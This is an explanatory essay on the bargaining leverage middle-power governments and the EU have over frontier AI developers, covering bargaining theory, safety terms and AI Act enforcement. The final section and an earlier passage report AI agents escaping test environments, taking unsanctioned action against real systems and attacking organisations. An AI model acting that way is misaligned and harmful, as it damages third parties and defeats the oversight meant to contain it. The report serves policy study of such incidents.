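# Bargaining leverage of middle-power governments over frontier AI developers

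## The governments, the companies and the safety terms at stake

Middle-power leverage over frontier AI developers is the ability of states such as the United Kingdom, France, Canada and Japan to change what those developers do by offering or withholding something they cannot easily replace. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose models (systems such as ChatGPT or Claude, which handle a wide range of tasks) at or near the highest capability available. Nearly all such companies are American or Chinese. But middle powers have customers, electricity, building land, factories on which the chip industry depends, hospital records, and government scientists who know how to test models. It is an open question whether they can use these to make AI safer, and much of the advice they receive is about using them to get data centres and access to models instead.

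### Which states count as middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, but in AI policy the term usually means a state with real economic or regulatory weight other than the United States or China. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* names Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe, among others. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, apply a stricter test, under which the jurisdiction must host no frontier developer. They take their frontier threshold, 10^26 computing operations in training, from a Californian law. By published estimates, Mistral AI of France and Cohere of Canada fall below that threshold, although both train and release their own general-purpose models. The United Kingdom is harder to classify because Google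 DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American parent.

The European Union can count as one actor or as twenty-seven, depending on the issue. The EU AI Act sets common rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission enforces them across a market of about 450 million people. But national governments decide on planning permission, most taxes, hospitals and national security. A company that wants to sell a model in France therefore answers to the Commission, while one that wants to build a data centre there negotiates with the French government. Data protection falls in between, because national authorities enforce a common EU law. The United Kingdom, which left the Union in 2020, holds both kinds of power, but over a much smaller market.

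### Where the developers, the money and the chips are

As of late 2026, the leading developers are Anthropic and OpenAI, both in San Francisco, and Google, in nearby Mountain View. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are behind them and release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, reports that the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States and China.

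Revenue figures become outdated quickly. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to the company's stock-market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue had not changed for two months.

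The foreign share of this revenue is harder to establish. Eastmoney's Chinese-language news brief *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports, from the company's listing documents, that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. That is roughly $1.5 billion, spread across every other country. If the share has held since, foreign customers paid Anthropic about $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and any single middle power accounted for a small part of it. OpenAI has postponed any stock-market listing until 2027 and will presumably not publish a comparable prospectus before then.

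Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States. American customers still provide most of the company's revenue, which is possible because subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of the total in 2025.

The middle powers are weaker still in computing capacity, the stock of specialised chips on which companies train and run models. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG, puts the United States at about 75% of the frontier total, China at 15%, the EU at less than 5% and everyone else at about 5%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, found similar shares for the United States and China in May 2025, and judged that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, now play marginal roles. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects no quick reversal, with Europe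 at around 5% in 2031.

However, foreign companies may own the AI chips a country hosts. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of those chips are in other countries. If an American company owns a data centre in Sweden or Canada, the host government has jurisdiction over the building and its power supply, but the company decides what runs there.

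### Safety terms, from weakest to strongest

A safety term is a checkable obligation on a developer that reduces a serious risk. A general promise to take safety seriously does not qualify, because nobody could check whether the company had kept it. Governments might ask for six such terms: published safety policies, incident reports, pre-deployment evaluation, security standards, a right to delay release, and a right to halt training. These are listed roughly in order of how much control the developer gives up, though strict security standards could easily burden a developer more than a two-week delay.

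A company that publishes a safety policy states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. This takes some staff time and risks embarrassment or legal trouble if the company later departs from the policy. Anyone can check that the policy exists, but checking that the company follows it requires inside information. The company can also rewrite the policy unless some further obligation prevents it.

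Incident reports oblige a developer to tell a government when something has gone wrong, for example when a model has helped someone carry out a cyberattack. Filing a report takes little work, but the developer loses discretion over whether to disclose bad news that may interest regulators, customers and litigants. Compliance is hard to check because the developer is often the only witness, so a government needs whistleblowers, user complaints or its own tests to compare against the reports. In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month. The effect of reporting rules also depends on what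 counts as an incident. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and EU rules which found that neither requires developers to report near misses or provides a way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.

Pre-deployment evaluation brings in outsiders to test a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards before release. The developer has to provide engineers' time and access to a confidential product, and to allow days for the testing. For example, an American executive order of June 2026 calls for developers to voluntarily let government agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The burden seems bearable. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the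 company even though it will not slow down on its own.

Testers can easily tell whether they got access, but it is harder to establish that the company released the same model they tested. In November 2026, Anthropic published a prototype that proves cryptographically that an output came from a particular model, without revealing the model. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile, the company regards the prototype as intermediate research and has no plans to deploy it.

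Security standards protect the trained model, and the methods behind it, from theft by criminals or foreign intelligence services. They cost money for equipment and vetting, and they slow researchers down by restricting how they move files. Developers have reason to pay for some of this themselves, because they lose a product if a model is stolen. A government would have to bargain for the extra protection needed to stop a hostile state, beyond what a company buys for itself. Auditors and testers hired to break in can check compliance, but they have to repeat the checks whenever the systems change, and a clean audit doesn't prove that the systems are secure.

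A right to delay release would let a government hold back a model until it had seen a result it asked for. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If all of that growth came from new models, and a one-month delay moved the whole curve back by a month, the company would lose about a third of the rise, or $1.8 billion, in a quarter. This estimate is crude, because some of the growth would surely have come anyway. It also leaves out the loss from customers who leave, and Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases appear. A middle power can normally order a delay only in its own country, which would cost the developer far less. Delaying a worldwide release would require the developer's consent. A breach would be obvious because releases are public, but the developer could keep using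 the unreleased model for its own research without outsiders noticing.

A right to halt training is the most demanding term, because it stops the company from making its next product. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as building AI that improves AI, and reports the company's warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. According to Sacra, Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Part of the capacity covered by these commitments serves customers rather than training. If training were halted, Anthropic would still owe the full amount while its competitors caught up, and it is difficult to imagine what one middle power could offer in exchange for that right.

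Verifying a halt requires knowing where large numbers of chips are and what they are being used for. Monitoring the leading developers would not be enough, since Epoch AI judged in 2026 that they use only part of the world's AI computing capacity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty for such a halt, gives the United States and China the leading role in verification. Other states might join its governing council if they have "significant power or specific leverage over AI development".

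### Why these governments have to bargain

Governments normally deal with a dangerous product by regulating its maker, but middle powers can only partly do this with AI because companies train the models abroad, under another state's law. A model acquires its capabilities in training, and every application later built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children, where the developer's choice of training data and safety measures determines whether a model can produce it. If it can, people can produce such imagery wherever the model is available. The same goes for help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer networks.

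Existing law constrains developers only weakly. Schwab and colleagues found that 22% of the provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, and almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models have any power to act on their findings. These bodies therefore see a model before release only if the developer agrees.

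The United States government is in a different position because it can restrict access to developers' models, as it did in June 2026. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment describe the episode in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). Less than two weeks after Anthropic extended Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, Washington told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6, and later lifted both restrictions. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the order to Anthropic took effect within days, and businesses that reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time. The paper concludes that a state can lose the best models for its own defence while attackers keep models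 nearly as good.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) finds that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities by itself, though its assessment of what they could do together is more hopeful. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose critique Schwab and colleagues discuss at length, argues that these states' attempts to constrain frontier development through domestic law were always marginal and are now counterproductive. He would have them govern how people use AI at home instead. He has a point about enforcement, which is politically fragile when the company and its government are both American. But rules on use come too late to address anything the developer has already settled in training, or an accident during testing, before there are any users. A middle power that wants to reduce those risks needs the developer to do something it is not obliged to do, so it must have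 something to offer in return.

### Safety terms or investment

Suppose a government controls a building site with a large power connection, and an American developer wants it. The government can ask for jobs, a data centre and guaranteed access to the developer's models for local firms. It can also ask for early access to the models for its testers and require the developer to report incidents. It can ask for all of these, but each condition makes the site less attractive compared with one in a neighbouring country, and once the government has given the site away, it can't bargain with it again.

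Most published advice favours the first list. Chatham House, a London think tank, has recommended that middle powers offer frontier companies specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing infrastructure. Another of its analyses treats cheap energy and cool climates as leverage for building a national AI industry. Winter-Levy and his colleagues want governments to find a position in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. *Canada's AI Playbook*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a related choice in Canada's own lawmaking, where the country has traded comprehensive AI legislation for sovereign capacity and narrower laws.

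The economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the whole approach in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026). She argues that if Europe offers permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for frontier models, it will end up more dependent on American companies than before. She and the dealmakers disagree about access and independence, and a government could side with either without obtaining any safety terms.

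The two lists overlap a little. Early access for a government's testers is both a form of access and a safety term, and a duty to report incidents burdens a developer so little that a government could add it to an investment deal. It could not add a right to delay a release so easily, and a government that wants that right has to decide how much investment it is prepared to lose for it.

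## What makes an asset bargaining leverage

A government has leverage over a developer only if it holds something the developer cannot replace cheaply, for example by getting the same thing in another country at the same price. If the developer would have agreed to the government's terms anyway, the government did not use leverage to get them.

Governments can also influence companies through legal authority, persuasion and inducements. Legal authority lets a government order a company within its jurisdiction to do something and punish it for refusing, whether or not the company wants anything from the state. Persuasion changes what the developer believes. For example, government testers might show engineers a weakness in a model's safeguards, and the engineers might then fix it for their own reasons. An inducement is something a government gives to attract a company, such as a subsidy, land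 or a fast permit. It becomes leverage only if the government would actually refuse it to a company that rejected the attached condition, and if other governments could not easily match it, as they can with most tax breaks.

These categories overlap in practice. A regulator that may ban a product has authority, but if the law lets it choose when to act, it also has leverage, because it can trade leniency for cooperation. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics* (Debaere, 2025) describes geoeconomics as the study of how governments use economic strength to influence foreign entities they mostly do not control directly. Canada is in that position with a developer in San Francisco.

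### From trade dependence to chokepoints

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic idea in a 1945 book that drew on Nazi Germany's trade with eastern Europe. If a small country sells much of its harvest to one large buyer and could not easily find another, the buyer gains influence because it can stop buying. According to Wagner's *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988), Hirschman thought this power could arise from ordinary trade, without any plan or subsidy by the larger country.

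In *Interdependence in World Politics*, a chapter from a book first published in 1977, Keohane and Nye (2012) turned this into a general account. When two parties depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one has a bargaining advantage because it would lose less if the relationship changed. They apply this to companies and governments as well as pairs of states. But they call it only a first approximation, since a weaker state may care more about the issue or be more united. Canada, for instance, could use its strong position on oil and gas exports in disputes with the United States without fearing military retaliation.

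*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) looks at networks instead of pairs. Banks around the world arrange payments through one messaging service, SWIFT, and a state with jurisdiction over such a hub can watch the traffic or deny others access. Farrell and Newman call the power to deny access the "chokepoint effect". They think only the United States, the European Union, increasingly China and perhaps one or two others can benefit from this kind of power, though smaller states may be able to cause disruption. Most middle powers acting alone would therefore have to rely on holding something specific that a developer needs.

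### The five tests

An asset gives a government leverage only to the extent that it is worth more to the developer than the developer's next-best option. Keohane and Nye give the example of two countries that each import 35% of their petroleum. If one could switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other could not, only the second is seriously vulnerable. Similarly, a country that hosts a large share of a developer's computing has little leverage if the developer could move the work elsewhere within weeks.

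An asset gives a government leverage only if the government can live with withholding it. Otherwise, nobody will believe its threat to do so. In the early 1970s, the Soviet Union bought so much American grain that US prices rose dramatically. If the sales had stopped, the United States could have stored the grain, let domestic prices fall or given more food aid, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and cut meat consumption. Keohane and Nye conclude that the United States could use the trade as a political tool. A government that has already promised its voters a data centre is closer to the Soviet Union's position, because it would find a refusal harder to live with.

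The ministry that negotiates must control the asset, either by holding it or by being able to direct whoever does. Keohane and Nye apply this condition to US grain exports, which Washington could use as leverage only as long as interest groups that wanted more sales did not control the policy. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could make internet companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off other states. In a middle power, a technology ministry may want safety terms while a grid operator allocates the electricity, hospitals hold the records and the finance ministry wants the construction jobs.

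*Lawful linkage.* The law has to let the government tie the asset to the safety term. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) shows what such a tie can achieve. Suppose two projects cost 3 each, and each is worth 2 to one neighbour and 4 to the other. If the neighbours discuss the projects separately, the keener one pays for both, because the other would never pay 3 for a benefit of 2. But if the keener neighbour can credibly refuse to do either project unless the other takes one on, the other pays 3 for benefits worth 4, and the keener neighbour's cost falls from 6 to 3. A government cannot use building permits this way if its planning law lets officials refuse them only on planning grounds. If officials demand model testing in return for a permit, a court may strike out the condition.

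*Durability.* An asset is more useful if the government can still withhold it after signing. For example, a government can stop renewing a licence but cannot take back land after transferring the title. The theory of the obsolescing bargain holds that bargaining power moves back to the host state once the company has built something it cannot move. Chatham House advises governments that align with a superpower to specify in writing when either side may suspend the arrangement. Even an asset that the government can still withhold can lose value. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance that draws on a June 2026 workshop, warns that leverage may be a "depreciating asset", because a country may be able to threaten a provider only once before the provider diversifies.

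Control and lawful linkage are nearly pass-or-fail conditions, because a ministry that lacks either has nothing to bargain with. The asset's value and what the ministry would lose by withholding it are matters of degree, and bargaining theory can show how they combine.

### How two parties divide a gain

The mathematician John Nash asked what two rational parties should each expect from a deal that either could refuse. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that the parties know each other's preferences and bargain equally well. He measured each party's gain from the outcome without a deal, which he set at zero, and imposed three conditions on the result:

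- The parties never settle for one deal if another would be better for both.
- If they would choose a deal from a long list of options, they still choose it when some of the other options disappear.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.

The only outcome that meets all three conditions is the one that makes the product of the two gains largest. If the parties can pay each other in money, and each values money in proportion to the amount, they make the same money profit. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) starts from different conditions and reaches a different solution, but it also divides a simple sum of money equally. Without money, the gains can differ. In one of Nash's examples, two people barter things such as a book, a ball and a pen, and the solution gives one a gain of 12 and the other a gain of 5. An equal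 split is therefore only a rough guide to a deal over safety terms, which have no market price.

In a hypothetical example, a government controls a building site with a power connection, worth 100 to a developer. The developer's next-best site is worth 80, so it will concede at most 20. The government would lose nothing by handing over the site, but ministers have staked their industrial policy on the deal and would be 50 worse off without it.

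If the developer concedes *t*, it gains 20 − *t* compared with no deal, and the government gains 50 + *t*. Their combined gain is 70 whatever *t* is. An equal split gives each of them 35, so *t* is −15, which means the government pays the developer 15 to take a site that the developer already preferred.

Now suppose that losing the deal would cost the government only 10. The joint gain is 30, each side gets 15, and the developer concedes 5. In general:

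*concession = ½ × (the asset's value over the alternative − the government's loss without a deal)*

A government can therefore improve its terms as much by reducing its own loss by 10 as by making the site worth 10 more to the developer.

Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, criticises the scenario *Europe 2031* for suggesting that Europe should concede almost anything for access to frontier models. She objects more to the concessions than to the belief that Europe must have these models. But in Nash's bargaining model the concessions follow from the belief, because a government that expects ruin without a deal will concede a lot even if its own assets are excellent. It could reduce the loss it expects by working out which tasks need a frontier model. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance regards this distinction between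 frontier and "good enough" AI as critical and often unresolved.

Real negotiations also depend on private information, impatience and third parties, which this arithmetic leaves out. The government does not know how good the developer's alternative to a deal is, and the developer has an incentive to exaggerate it. Wagner points out that the party that needs the deal less may be the more impatient one. A developer that loses revenue every month it waits for a data centre might give in before a ministry does. A third party can also change what a deal is worth. The US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models, and a company's promise of access is worth less if its home government can cancel it.

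### Competing demands on one asset

Suppose the government in the example could bargain for the full 20. If it takes 15 in investment, only 5 is left, so the developer would rather use the other site than also accept a safety term that costs it 10. The government can have the safety term and up to 10 of investment, or up to 20 of investment without the safety term.

Wagner argues more generally, against Keohane and Nye, that being less dependent does not by itself give a state political influence. The state has to give up some economic benefit in exchange for a political concession, and both sides must prefer this to bargaining over the economic gains alone. A state that has already taken the best economic terms it can get has nothing left to trade. Wagner's example is a large country that sets its tariffs to get as much as possible from trade, and so cannot use that trade for political influence.

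A government should therefore ask for the safety term only if it values the term more than the investment it would give up. If the investment is worth 10 and the term is worth 12 to the government, it should ask for the term. If the term is worth only 8, it should take the investment. Much of the benefit of safer models goes to people in other countries, whom a national government may leave out of its calculation. A term worth 100 to the world could easily be worth 8 to the country bargaining for it.

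Some evidence suggests that governments put a low value on such terms. The Stanford memo reports that cyberattacks, biosecurity and rogue AI agents have not been central to debates about AI sovereignty, because many countries see them as remote or less urgent than access and economic development. It adds that this could change as dangerous capabilities spread. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, objects to spending a country's scarce leverage over the United States for the world's benefit. The objection seems right for terms that mostly benefit other countries, but less convincing for incident reports, which could help a country protect its own hospitals and banks.

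### How a binding law can raise the concession

Nash's solution assumes that the two sides are equally good bargainers. Any deal between the least the government would accept and the most the developer would concede is better for both than no deal, so each knows that the other could still give way. Schelling argued that one side can gain an advantage by visibly giving up its own freedom to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller does best to accept $16,000.

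The essay became part of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing the idea at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. One of his examples is an American administration negotiating under limits set by Congress, when Congress will clearly not reconvene in time to change them.

A statute could do the same for the government in the invented example. Suppose parliament bars the ministry from releasing the site unless the developer accepts the safety term, which costs the developer 10, and also forbids any subsidy. The developer can take the site and gain 10, or leave and gain nothing, so it accepts. Without the statute, the government would have paid the developer 15. The government would still lose 50 if the deal failed, but the developer can't exploit this because ministers can no longer make concessions.

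The ban on subsidies is essential because without it, the developer could accept the safety term and ask for 25 in return. If the term is worth 10 to the government, this brings both sides back to the original split. Schelling noticed a similar problem in wage negotiations, where a side that has committed to a wage figure can use fringe benefits as a way out, which weakens the commitment.

A commitment of this kind can also fail because it requires too much. If the statute required a term that cost the developer 25, the developer would take the other site and the government would lose 50. This could easily happen by accident because legislators write the law before they know what alternatives a particular developer will have. Vague wording causes the opposite problem. If the statute requires "appropriate testing", the company can offer cheap tests and ministers can accept them without openly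 breaking the law.

The developer must also believe that the law will stay in force. In a parliamentary system, a government with a secure majority can often amend its own statute, so the company may wait for the change. EU law is harder to change, but Leicht notes that the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act. An independent regulator may be more credible than a minister. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

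The developer can use the same tactic, for example by announcing that it gives every government identical terms and that an exception for one would force it to make exceptions for all. If it does this before parliament acts, a sensible government will take the announcement into account. If the two sides commit to incompatible positions at about the same time, there is no deal, even though both wanted one.

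### Repeated dealings, rival hosts and willing developers

The arithmetic so far covers one government, one developer and one deal. But a developer may come back for a second site or a public contract, and it will be more likely to believe a government's threat to refuse if that government refused the first time. Accepting a loss of 50 once can therefore make sense for the government if it improves its terms in several later negotiations. But the developer also has a reputation to protect. According to Schelling, the advantage goes to the party that can point to more negotiations in which a concession now would hurt it. A developer that deals with thirty governments will usually have this advantage over a small state. The European Commission is in a stronger position than a small state because it deals with every large developer at once. Repeated negotiations also give the developer time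 to find other suppliers, and Keohane and Nye warn that attempts to exploit dependence tend to provoke counterstrategies.

Competition between host states is a bigger problem for the model. Suppose the developer's next-best site, worth 80, is in a neighbouring country whose government would also lose 50 without the deal. The neighbour would then pay a subsidy of up to 50, making its site worth 130 to the developer. The home government has to pay at least 30 to match that offer, twice what it paid when it bargained alone. Suppose instead that neither country pays subsidies and both require the safety term that costs the developer 10. The neighbour's site is then worth 70, so the developer can't escape the term by moving, and the most it would concede at home rises from 20 to 30.

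So the two governments do much better if they agree on a common condition, but each could then win the data centre by quietly dropping it. Leicht sees "great rewards for defection" in one proposal for middle powers to jointly threaten digital infrastructure, and milder schemes create the same temptation. The Stanford memo argues that if middle powers tried to build an independent alternative to American and Chinese AI, Washington would have a reason to break up the group by offering deals to individual members. Brookings is more optimistic, arguing that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough capital, technology and market scale to matter. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls on Britain to help organise such cooperation. A common law is a firmer basis for this than a joint declaration, because a member state cannot lawfully waive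 it for a company it hopes to attract.

Rivalry between developers can also help governments. If two developers want the same site and each would concede up to 20, the government can have them bid against each other and get close to 20. This works only if such sites are scarce, and a neighbouring country with a similar site would remove much of the advantage.

Developers may also want some safety rules, in which case the rules burden them less than the example assumes. Government testers who find a dangerous flaw before release may save the company from a scandal. A term is also easier for a developer to accept if another government has already obtained it. A company that gives American agencies their 30 days of testing before release could probably admit a second government's testers during the same month with little extra work. A middle power should be able to get this kind of access without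 giving up a valuable site. But if the company would have allowed the tests anyway, the agreement changes little, except that the company may find it harder to stop them later.

Some rules are acceptable to a developer only if its competitors have to follow them too. For example, delaying a release might cost a company five times as much if its rival doesn't have to wait, because it would lose customers in the meantime. A ministry with one building site can impose rules only on the company that wants the site, while a rule for everyone who sells in a market also applies to that company's competitors there.

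## Access to markets and the power to regulate

The argument that market access gives a government leverage has four premises: the market is valuable to developers, the government can close it or fine companies that sell in it, developers would rather comply than leave, and they then apply the required changes worldwide. If the last premise is false, the government may still protect its own users from some harms, but it does little to stop someone abroad from using a model to attack its hospitals.

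The European Union is the main test of whether market access and regulation give middle powers leverage over frontier AI developers, because its market is much larger than any other middle power's and it has detailed rules for the models themselves.

### What the market is worth

The estimate above puts Anthropic's foreign revenue at $5.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If 25% of that came from the EU, which is only a guess, losing the EU market would cost the company about $1.4 billion every three months. Anthropic could move a data centre to another country, but it could not recover this revenue by moving, because its customers would stay in the EU.

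Market access also gives a government lasting leverage, because it can close its market next year to a product it admits today. But if Europe withheld access, its companies would lose tools they have built into their work, and its security teams would lose models that help them find flaws before attackers do. A threat to fine a developer, or to keep one dangerous model off the market, is therefore easier to believe than a threat to ban the company.

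### Whom the European rules cover

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, began as a law about applications of AI. Lawmakers added the underlying models after ChatGPT launched (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*). The rules apply to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, for example as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app.

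All these companies must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information about their models to businesses that build on them, although the Act exempts some freely licensed models from these two duties.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold that Schwab and colleagues use to define the frontier. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

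The law then imposes four duties on the developer, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online in *Article 55*. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

### The Code of Practice and who signed it

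These duties are vague, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

CSET (2025), a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, describes how the safety chapter works. Before release, the developer must assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and compares the result with limits it wrote down beforehand. If a risk exceeds its limit, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It should release the model only when every risk is acceptable. But the developer chooses the limits, so a company with a high tolerance for risk can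 follow the procedure and still release a model that a more cautious one would hold back.

The reporting terms are more precise. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists cyberattacks and model theft among the reportable incidents.

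The Code therefore contains versions of four of the six safety terms: a safety policy, incident reports, evaluation before release and security standards. Each could be stronger. Companies mostly evaluate their own models, and CSET notes that they need to publish only summaries of their policies and model reports, and only in limited circumstances.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere among 21 companies that signed in full. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

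These signatures are weak evidence of leverage. Several of the companies already had safety policies, and by signing they gained legal certainty about a law they had to obey in any case. However, CSET judged the chapter much more rigorous than industry practice at the time, so a company that follows it fully should be doing more than before.

### What the Commission can do

For the first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking its rules. It gained the power to do so on 2 August 2026, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

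The European Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the source code, the trained model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the company's own staff have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. Few governments have ever obtained this kind of access through voluntary requests.

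Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern, and can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that ignores a request can be fined. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a model kept off the market even before it opens formal proceedings, if an initial examination suggests a breach and a risk of serious damage. The Commission can therefore delay a release, but only in Europe, and the Act gives it no express right to halt training.

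Article 93 also allows bargaining. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer to reduce a risk. If the Commission accepts, it can make the offer binding and close the matter. A developer that fears a restriction might concede more than the general rules require, and the concession would be enforceable, unlike a promise in a memorandum of understanding.

The maximum fine, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so if "preceding" means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, the most it could pay for a decision made in 2026 is:

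*3% × $4.6 billion = $138 million*

The company took in more than that every day in the third quarter of 2026. But a fine decided in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, which was $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, those three quarters total $45.6 billion, and the maximum fine is almost $1.4 billion even without the first quarter.

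That is about a week's revenue, or what the company would lose in three months without the EU market, by the guess above. A restriction could last much longer, so the power to restrict sales is the stronger threat, though the Commission could more easily impose the fine. The Commission must also consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

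A staff shortage may constrain the Commission more than these legal limits do. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They had assumed that only five to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold. They wanted the Commission to concentrate on the frontier. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission must not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, because discrimination and other harms to rights matter too. The Commission probably has too few staff to satisfy both sides.

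### Agents that escaped from tests

The first serious use of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission began with talks. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported them on 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers took effect. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Office's requests to leading developers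 covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisation.

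The law obliged the companies to answer the Commission's requests. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* quotes a lawyer, Elisabetta Righini, who points out that refusing a request or giving misleading answers is punishable in itself. Before August the Commission could only try to persuade companies, and it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The prospect of the new powers may have contributed to that decision, but Anthropic was opening Mythos to other governments at about the same time, so it might have agreed anyway.

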